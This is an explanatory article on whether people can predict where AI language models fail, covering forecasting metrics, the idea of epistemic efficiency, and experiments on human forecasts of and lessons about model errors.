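# Whether Humans Can Predict Where Current AI Systems Fail

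## What it means to predict an AI system's failures

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text, and often images, to answer whatever a user asks. Their abilities are uneven. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it by working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

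In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 544 elementary questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

Could anyone have predicted that the mugs would cause trouble? People who give work to an AI system rely on such guesses all the time, because they check the answers they distrust and accept the rest. How good those guesses are is an empirical question, and defining a good guess takes some care.

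The mug question is not a random example, because Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, kept only questions that at least one model in a panel from mid-2026 got wrong. Such contrasts also go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that every leading model scored below 1% after the benchmark's release in March 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. ARC Prize later reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this newer model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next. So a claim about what AI cannot do needs to specify the model, the date and the set-up.

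### Four things a person might predict

An AI system's average score is the easiest thing to forecast. On *Humanity's First Exam*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single tries right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gets 91.2%. Someone who guessed "low to middle nineties" for both would have done well but missed a difference that matters to anyone who needs the right answer every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in families of four closely related versions and estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The estimates were 92.4% of families for Astra and 63.0% for Opus, a gap of 29 points, compared with under seven on single tries.

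Predicting success on one particular item, or instance-level prediction, is harder. The model's own results on similar questions help surprisingly little here. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family of four versions of a question, it usually failed only one version (in 61% to 85% of such families) and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. Other models' results are more informative. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three versions together had only 11. Something in that version's picture or wording made it hard, though the people who had checked it for ambiguity found nothing wrong with it.

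A person may also be able to name the kind of error a system will make without knowing which answers will contain it. About 73% of the wrong answers on this test were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Another 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle when the question had changed its key condition. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the errors, and a second model agreed with it on 84% of cases. A user who knows these patterns can tell which answers to check, but not which of them are wrong.

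Finally, a user can predict an error's direction, meaning whether an estimate will be too high or too low. More than half of the counting errors were near misses. A user who knows only that a count may be off by one should recount, but a user who knows that the model tends to leave out half-hidden objects could simply add one. Direction is the most useful thing to know about an error, and the strictest standard below depends on it.

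### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts about single items usually come as probabilities, which can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so the system should get about 80% of the items right when a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of success. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to items the system gets right than to items it gets wrong. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

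Two common penalties combine both qualities in a single number. Write $p_i$ for the probability that a forecaster gives to success on item $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the system gets it right and 0 if it does not. Then, over $n$ items,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose four people forecast a system's success on each of ten questions, and the system gets eight right.

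| Forecaster | Probability of success | Calibration | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% on every question | perfect | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 60% on the eight successes, 40% on the two failures | too timid | 1 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Cleo | 99% on every question | overconfident | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Dan | 50% on every question | too timid | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Ana knows only the system's average. Ben can pick out exactly the two questions the system will fail, but he does not trust his own judgement, so his penalties are almost the same as hers. Ben is the better person to ask for someone with time to check only two answers, which is a reason to report the AUC alongside the penalties. Cleo beats Dan's coin-flipping on Brier score but not on log loss, because log loss grows without limit as a forecaster becomes more certain of something false.

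### Efficiency

All of these measures compare a forecast with what happened. A person's foresight can also be compared with the system's own judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this comparison precise in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He defines an agent as efficient, "relative to you" and "within a domain", if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance".

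A system is *epistemically efficient* relative to some people, in a domain, if they cannot predict the direction of its errors there. It is *instrumentally efficient* relative to them if they cannot think of a strategy within the domain that serves its goal better than the one it picks. Neither requires perfection. In Yudkowsky's example, even a superintelligence could not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But people should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use any reasoning that led them to this conclusion to correct the estimate itself.

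The epistemic form is easy to write down. Let $A$ be the system's estimate, $X$ the truth and $I$ everything the person knows, including the estimate once they have seen it. Efficiency relative to that person means

$$E[A - X \mid I] = 0.$$

If the person can instead tell that the expected error is a nonzero number $b$, then subtracting $b$ from the estimate lowers its expected squared error by $b^2$. A predictable bias therefore means that the system left out a correction that would have improved its estimate on average.

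Yudkowsky's main analogy is with the prices of heavily traded shares. These prices are often wrong and sometimes fall sharply, but anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes in them a month ahead is mistaken. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a later statement of the idea on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains why: people who know better trade on what they know, and their trades move the price until they can no longer profit from that knowledge. Language models have nothing quite like this. When a user notices a bias in a chatbot, the bias remains unless the developers find out and train it away. The argument that an AI system will be efficient therefore has to rest on the system's own ability to notice the biases its users notice.

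Yudkowsky's example of the instrumental form is chess. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, so when it makes a move that looks bad, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Yudkowsky did not extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think, who might have found a better move.

Whether a system is efficient depends on whom it is compared with. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to most human players, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. A modest advantage is not enough, because a player who usually loses to a slightly stronger opponent will still recognize some of that opponent's blunders. The domain matters just as much for systems with a jagged profile, which excel at some tasks people find hard and fail some they find easy. Any test of efficiency,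 including one of GPT-6.2 Astra, therefore has to specify both the people and the domain.

### Does anything depend on so strong a property?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted it in the comments below the article. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. Being efficient relative to people means, roughly, being smarter than they are in every way, while most discussions concern systems that are smarter in only some ways. He saw no qualitative change in the safety problem or in economic value when a system moves from the second group to the first. He thought efficiency was sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. He added that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and that he was willing, as a first step, to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

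Yudkowsky replied that enough cognitive power would very plausibly produce efficiency, which has precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. He also valued the concept as a short answer to a common mistake, in which people say that an advanced AI will pursue a goal in one way when they can already think of a better way themselves. It also distinguishes superintelligences from corporations, which make obvious mistakes for years. He conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

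Christiano seems right that an AI system can be dangerous or valuable well short of efficiency. But he allowed that the threshold is fundamental on one measure, how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. That measure matters when someone decides whether to check a system's work. Reviewers have something to contribute unless the system is efficient relative to them, in which case their corrections will on average not improve its answers and may make them worse.

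### Unpredictable is not the same as efficient

How often a system errs is separate from whether people can foresee its errors, so a system whose failures nobody can foresee is not necessarily very good. There are four cases, since errors can be rare or frequent and, either way, foreseeable or unforeseeable.

| | People can foresee the errors | People cannot foresee the errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors are rare** | Users can avoid or check a few known weak spots | Users can mostly rely on the system, but have no idea where to look for the exceptions |
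| **Errors are frequent** | Users know what not to delegate | Users have to check everything or accept many mistakes |

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on *Humanity's First Exam* are rare and, after some testing, predictable. On an average question, it has a 97.9% chance of answering correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times. These figures are close because the model fails the same few questions nearly every time, so a user who has seen it fail one of them can expect it to fail that question again. By contrast, the models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 were predictable but unreliable. Anyone who forecast a very low score would have been right, but nobody would have relied on those models to play the games.

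Google's small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite comes close to the lower right. It answers Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on 68.7% of single tries. At least one of four tries succeeds 83.6% of the time, but all four succeed only 52.6% of the time, so on many questions the outcome changes from one run to the next. On those questions, even a person who knew the model's record perfectly could not say how the next run would go. The model is unreliable, and its errors are hard to predict because they are frequent and haphazard. People can still do better than it does at tasks such as counting mugs.

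Seeing the answer also changes what a person can predict. Suppose a system guesses people's heights with a large random error. Nobody can predict whether its next guess will be too high or too low, but once it guesses that an adult is 2.6 metres tall, everybody can tell that the guess is too high. The system was never efficient, even though its errors were unpredictable in advance, because an efficient system's errors must stay unpredictable after a person has seen the estimate and compared it with everything else they know.

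Conversely, a forecast can be efficient even if it nearly always misses. Today's share price, for example, will almost certainly differ from the price a month from now, but it can still be an efficient forecast as long as nobody can predict whether the price will rise or fall.

### When foresight counts against a system

Predicting an AI system's error shows that the system is inefficient only if the prediction improves on the system's own answer or stated confidence.

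On a yes/no question, a person who has good reason to think the system is more likely wrong than right can reverse its answer and expect to do better. A person with a weaker suspicion would keep the answer but may still improve on the system's confidence. Suppose a system states 95% confidence on a certain type of question and is right 70% of the time. A user who notices this and assigns 70% instead gets a log loss of 0.61 on those questions, against 0.93 for the system. That is an inefficiency, even though the user would not change any answers. If the system had stated 70% itself, the user would have foreseen just as many errors but would not have improved on its forecast.

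Predicting that a model will fail reveals less about the right answer when the question is open. Another item in *Humanity's First Exam* is to name the colours of five letters in a neon sign, in order. Someone who expects the model to get this wrong can rule out only the sequence it gives, which leaves many others. They have a reason to look at the sign themselves, or to trust the model's confidence less, but they won't have a better answer until they look. If the answer were a count or a price, knowing whether the model's answer was too high or too low would narrow the possibilities.

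A disagreement between a person and the model also does not show by itself who is right. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test correctly, compared with Astra's 97.8% on the full set. If human and model errors were independent, the model would be right in about 82% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right. In a narrower domain where people rarely make mistakes and the model often does, the person could be more likely to be right.

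A comparison with the system's own confidence requires a record of that confidence when the system succeeds as well as when it fails. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not label the correct answers in the same way, so these models may hedge just as often when they are right.

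## Experiments in which people predict a model's answers in advance

The most direct way to test whether people can predict an AI system's performance is to show them a question, ask how likely the system is to answer it correctly, and compare their forecast with the result. Three projects from 2023 to 2025 used this method or a similar one. Two Harvard economists, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, ran the cleanest version. They suspected that people rely on human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for an AI system.

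### Forecasting ChatGPT on school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics that runs from fourth grade to the end of high school. They had about 41 adults answer each question online and used the share of wrong answers to measure its difficulty for humans. They then asked the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 each question once.

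ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. It got roughly a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including some that almost everyone answers correctly. How difficult people found a question explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 others predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Each participant first tried to solve ten questions, which gave them a sense of how hard the questions were. They then estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the other person had answered each one correctly. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. Neither group knew about the other.

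The average forecasts, 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for a person, were good, but participants spread their forecasts poorly across the questions. The slopes below give the change, in percentage points, for each extra percentage point of human difficulty.

| Who answers the questions | Forecast, easiest questions | Forecast, hardest questions | Slope of the forecasts | Slope of the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
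| ChatGPT 3.5 | about 90% | about 65% | −0.32 | about −0.1, with a standard error of about 0.1 |
| A random person | about 85% | about 30% | −0.65 | −1, by definition |

The true slope for people is −1 because difficulty is the share of people who get a question wrong. Participants therefore underestimated how much difficulty affects a person's accuracy and overestimated how much it affects ChatGPT's. They expected ChatGPT to do better than it did on easy questions and worse than it did on hard ones. The data are consistent with a weak link between human difficulty and ChatGPT's errors, but a link as strong as participants assumed is unlikely.

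Participants seem to have treated ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person, and those forecasts had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the −0.32 for ChatGPT. This explains why the slope for ChatGPT was only half of −0.65 more simply than the idea that participants half understood that ChatGPT is different.

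Participants were also very confident. Of the roughly 10,000 forecasts about ChatGPT, 43% gave it exactly a 100% chance of answering correctly, compared with 14% of the forecasts about people. Given how often ChatGPT failed even easy questions, many of these forecasts must have been wrong, and a single wrong forecast of 100% makes the average log loss infinite. Someone who ignored the questions and always forecast 82% would have had a Brier score of 0.15. Participants had some ability to tell which questions ChatGPT would get right, since their forecasts correlated with its results, though much less than forecasts about people correlated with people's results.

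### Why one easy mistake weighs so much

Projection also affects what people learn from a model's record. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a task $t$ has difficulty $\delta^H(t)$ for humans and $\delta^A(t)$ for the AI, and a person acts as if its difficulty for the AI were

$$\tilde\delta^A(t) = \lambda\,\delta^H(t) + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A(t),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. The person also assumes that the AI has a single level of ability, which helps it on every task. Teachers reason like this about students. Failing an easy question is a worse sign than failing a hard one, and solving a hard question is a better sign than solving an easy one. The reasoning works for students because they mostly find the same questions hard. It misleads when $\lambda$ is high and the AI finds other questions hard than people do.

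In one experiment, participants forecast ChatGPT's success on a hard question, saw how it had done on a different question, and revised their forecast. After a success, the forecast rose by an extra 0.16 points for each point of the seen question's difficulty, measured as the percentage of people who miss it. A success on a question that 87% of people miss raised the forecast by about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% miss. The effect was smaller after failures, at 0.08 per point, so a failure on an easy question lowered the forecast by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

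Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this a mistake in reasoning, since a typical user knows almost nothing about how a model works and human performance is a sensible first guess. A user who learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the false inferences but would need many more observations.

### Sixty rounds of delegation

The next experiment gave participants more observations. They saw 60 mathematics problems, half "blue" and half "green", and assigned each one to either a random person or an AI. They then learned whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more problems of each colour.

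The best choice was to use people for blue and the AI for green, which gives an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI for everything and 10.1 for using people for everything. In theory, a person who projects fully can never settle on this mixture. After seeing the AI beat people on the hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and so must be better at the easy ones too. If they never try the AI, they see nothing that could correct a low opinion of it.

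Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants used "Morgan", which had a name and a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. Others used a "black box" without these features. At the end, 34% of participants with Morgan used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The share who chose the best combination was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

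So most people in both groups found the right division of labour, and only a minority projected fully. The percentages are also weaker evidence for the black box than they appear, because they come from groups of 59 and 58 people. In an earlier and larger sample, of 150 and 159 people, fewer people fully adopted the AI with the black box, but no more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging how hard the two colours were for people, and for the second sample they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The black box also lowered participants' initial opinion of the AI, which could reduce full adoption without any change in projection. After adjusting for those opinions, the difference was about 20 percentage points.

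### Useless answers about car seats

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, instead of mathematics. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but only the first is a mistake one could imagine a person making.

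Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real failures like this, in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one a much more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers and two failures. Half saw reasonable failures and half saw strange ones. The strange failures lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of the parents who had seen strange failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, or only about 6 and 15 people.

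The parents estimated Dewey's overall accuracy and were not asked to predict which question it would get wrong next. The experiment is still useful because both groups judged the same chatbot, which most users found helpful. The parents took a strange error as a sign of low ability, but it came from a matching method that measures similarity differently from people.

### A better model can do worse in use

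Mathematics questions come from one narrow domain, and Dreyfuss and Raux chose them for the participants. In practice users decide for themselves what to ask, and that decision affects how well a model performs. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, built this into the way they evaluate models. A benchmark gives every model the same questions. Their measure of a model $f$ is instead

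$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of use that people give to question $x$ once they have formed an opinion of that model. They form it by generalizing: they see how the model handles one question, $x'$, and adjust their belief $b$ that it will handle another.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user has 100 questions of each kind. The user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic and gives it only the arithmetic questions, all of which it answers correctly. The second model's success at multivariable calculus convinces the user that it can do all mathematics, so the user gives it all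 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it is given is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

The second model has still given twice as many correct answers, so whether the user is worse off with it depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts $a$, the first model is worth 100 to the user and the second is worth $200 - 100a$. They tie at $a = 1$, and when $a$ is larger, the user is worse off with the better model. The user's false belief causes the whole loss, because anyone who knew about the gap would not use the second model for single-variable calculus and would gain 200.

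The same costs determine how confident a user should be before relying on an answer. Using an answer that is correct with probability $b$ gives an expected gain of $b - a(1-b)$, and not using it gives zero. Using it is therefore worthwhile when

$$b > \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% when the harm is 9 times the benefit, to 95% at 19 times and to 99% at 99 times.

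### Nineteen thousand judgements

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize from a model's answer on one question to its performance on another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered another question correctly, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from school to professional level) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles).

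People did not change their beliefs about the model for most random pairs of questions. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom should hardly affect beliefs about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to look for pairs that would change people's minds, so the collection contains far more of these than a random sample would. People reacted more to wrong answers than to right ones. One participant explained a change by saying, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

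These reactions were regular enough to predict. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained on the judgements and predicted which pairs of questions would change a person's belief with an AUC of 0.81. A simple baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct reached 0.60. Neither figure measures how well people predict a model's answers.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on 500 sampled pairs of questions. They compared what each model got right with beliefs they had estimated using BERT, not with predictions people made about these models. A correct answer earned $b$ points and a wrong one earned $a(1-b)$, so the score rises with confidence in correct answers and doubt about wrong ones. They divided the score by its maximum to put it between 0 and 1. Four of the eight models show the pattern.

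| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. At 50%, every question counts equally, and the estimated beliefs leaned towards confidence in the models, so the model with the most correct answers scored highest. At 99%, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a correct one, so the score is close to the average doubt about the questions a model failed. It was below 0.4 for every model, which means that the estimated beliefs gave wrong answers, on average, about a 60% chance of being correct.

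GPT-4 did slightly worse than the others here because its earlier answers are more often correct. The estimated beliefs depend on one earlier answer, and a correct one raises confidence in the next, even when the next is wrong. A weak model is more likely to have already made a mistake that lowers this confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can induce false confidence.

The explanation is plausible, but the reversal is tiny. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold, and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, where an error counts nine times as much as a correct answer. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on a model's failures, and a strong model has the fewest of those among the 500 pairs. The researchers found the same models in first and last place using a weighted log loss, but they calculated it from the same estimated beliefs. Those beliefs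 also don't reflect the models' reputations, because the survey never named a model. Real users in 2024 would probably have expected more of GPT-4 than of Alpaca before seeing any answers.

Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly but then failed a plain arithmetic problem. It also correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, but failed a nearly identical question. In both cases, people who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

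A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix did compare people's own beliefs with results. Participants judged answers to high-school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles without knowing whether they came from a person or a model. When the answers came from a person, higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy. For language models the relationship was much less clear. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the research, reports as a general finding that people are much worse at generalizing about language models than about other people. However, the experiment used 585 pairs of questions from only two tasks, and the human answers came from 15 people. Rambachan suggests in the article that inexperience may be part of the reason. If so, people could improve as they use the models more.

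### Carlini's forecasting game

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a public game on the website of the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Players see a task and enter the probability that GPT-4 solved it. The first task is to name the capital of France, and later ones include answering crossword clues, solving a Wordle puzzle and drawing the US flag. The game uses GPT-4 as it was at its launch in March 2023, and Carlini warns players that newer models probably behave very differently.

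The results page lists other players' average log loss on each of 28 tasks. The mean of these averages is 1.40, twice the 0.69 that a player gets by leaving every answer at 50%. A player who always gave the correct outcome a probability of 25% would get about the same loss. The players' average was better than 0.69 on only two tasks, the capital of France (0.12) and an integration problem (0.56). They did worst on "ASCII hello" (2.39). Their average loss was higher on the task of choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe (2.22) than on the equivalent task in chess (1.39).

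Log loss punishes confident mistakes so heavily that the players' worse-than-chance average is a poor guide to how well the typical player predicts what GPT-4 can do. Carlini's site displays one player's results next to the averages. That player had a mean loss of 1.23, but three tasks account for 60% of the total. On each of those three, the player gave a probability of 0.1% to what happened, for a loss of 6.91. On the other 25 tasks the mean loss was 0.55, better than coin-flipping. Confident mistakes by a minority of players could raise a crowd's average in the same way. If 80% of players were right about a task and 20% were wrong, and all of them were 99.9% sure, their average loss would be 1.38.

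So the game is good evidence that players were overconfident, but poor evidence about how well they could tell which questions the model would get right. The players also chose to take part, and Carlini did not draw his tasks at random. He asks visitors to send in questions that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses", and any group of forecasters will do badly on tasks that surprise people. The same players might have done much better on everyday work requests.

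### Forecasts of whole benchmarks

People have done better at forecasting the best model's score on a whole benchmark, even a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The forecasters had volunteered through a newsletter and social media, and most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

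| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores to 71.7% for software bugs and 24% for mathematics. A forecast of no change from those higher scores would still have missed by an average of 30 points.

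Earlier forecasts had been less accurate. In 2021, forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022, but it solved 50%. For mid-2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus made well-calibrated predictions for both MATH and MMLU, but on another site, Hypermind, the MMLU result of 86.4% fell far outside the predicted range.

Forecasting a model's benchmark score accurately does not require knowing which questions it will miss. A forecaster can extend a trend line, and too much optimism about some questions cancels too much pessimism about others. The participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment were within about two points of ChatGPT's average but still misjudged which questions it would miss. A company can use a benchmark forecast to estimate when a model will be good enough to buy, but an employee deciding which of its answers to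 check needs to predict individual errors. The employee also has only their own guess, which is usually less accurate than the median of 421 forecasts.

### Studies with newer models

All the models in these item-level experiments date from 2023 or earlier. A short search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that repeated the experiments with current models. People have had three more years to get used to chatbots, and may have learned that one impressive answer does not guarantee that the next will be good. The models have changed too. If their errors now follow what people find difficult more closely, projection will mislead people less. Researchers can measure whether this has happened without collecting human predictions.

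A repetition of the study would also have to rely mainly on the AUC, because almost everyone who trusts a model that rarely fails will seem well calibrated. Careless confidence leads to a poor score when a model fails 18% of questions, as ChatGPT 3.5 did. But GPT-6.2 Astra fails so rarely on *Humanity's First Exam* that a person who always gave it a 98% chance of being right would get a Brier score of 0.02 there.

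Two recent studies addressed related questions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which options an AI system would choose in a series of decision problems with no right or wrong answers. They projected their own choices onto the AI about as strongly as onto other people, but their average predictions about people were substantially more accurate. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI help to save them 68.5 seconds per task. They misjudged the actual saving in all four task categories, on both easy and difficult tasks.

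## Experiments that teach people where a model fails

The participants in these forecasting experiments had little information to base their predictions on, and many relied on human projection. Some researchers have instead tried teaching people where a particular model fails before they use it. The results are mixed, partly because researchers disagree about what a good lesson should improve.

### From a list of errors to a lesson

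Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) were the first to carry out all five steps of the procedure, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*.

1. Run the model on items with known answers and record its errors.
2. Find groups of similar items on which it makes many errors. A program turns each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together, and searches for neighbourhoods where people rely on the model too much or too little.
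3. Describe each group in words. A language model reads examples from inside and outside the group and writes a short description.
4. Teach people the descriptions, with advice to use or ignore the model.
5. Test what they have learned.

The third step takes several attempts. In one example, the group contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The program then found a photograph of a busy city street at night that matched the description but wasn't in the group, and the language model added to the description that the highway was uncongested.

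In each lesson, the learner answers a single item with the AI's answer in view, finds out who was right, and then reads about the group of items it belongs to. One lesson was about marketing questions, on which the AI was right 92% of the time and people 40%, so the advice was to rely on the AI.

### Coverage and error ratio

Not every group is worth a lesson. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures for choosing. Let $W$ be the items a model gets wrong, $C$ the items it gets right and $G$ a group of items. Then

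$$\text{coverage}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{error ratio}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|G \cap C|}.$$

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of errors per correct answer in the group.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 70 | 430 | 70% | 0.16 |
| Unit conversions | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.0 |
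| Roman numerals | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4.0 |

Unit conversions are the best category to warn users about. A user who stopped using the model for word problems would avoid most of its errors but lose 430 correct answers. The warning about Roman numerals is reliable but rarely useful.

How high the error ratio should be before people avoid the model depends on how much harm an error does. Avoiding the model on the word problems above is worthwhile only if an error does at least 6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (one divided by the error ratio). Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5, which means the model gets at least one item in three wrong.

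### Lessons that helped with photographs but not with exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested their lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects in MMLU with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which explained each of its answers in one sentence. About 50 people took part in each condition of the photograph study.

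| Who answered | Photographs, % correct | Exam questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI, after practice with feedback only | 80.4 | not tested |

The lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by 5.4 percentage points, but it is unclear whether the descriptions were responsible. One of them was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. People who only practised on examples and learned who was right scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between them and people who had full lessons is only slightly larger than its standard error of 1.9.

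On the exam questions, the lessons made no detectable difference. Given the standard errors, their true effect could be anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4. A difference was also hard to detect because the people without lessons had already seen much of what the lessons taught, on a card listing the AI's accuracy by subject, such as 85% for management and marketing and 42% for global facts. Mozannar and colleagues suggest another reason: GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, which warned everyone. Participants saw the AI's answer before deciding, so their scores partly reflect how well they noticed errors in a finished answer.

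### Looking for the weak step

Stringham and colleagues checked the procedure step by step to find out why it had failed with a language model. They first checked whether there was anything to teach, by using existing human labels, such as a question's subject or school-curriculum standard, to look for groups of questions above their threshold. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, two groups in the MMLU health subjects qualified, and they covered 36.7% of its errors there. Five groups qualified on MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, and covered 37.6% of its errors. Every group in the MMLU mathematics subjects qualified, so the lesson would have been not to use GPT-3.5 for mathematics.

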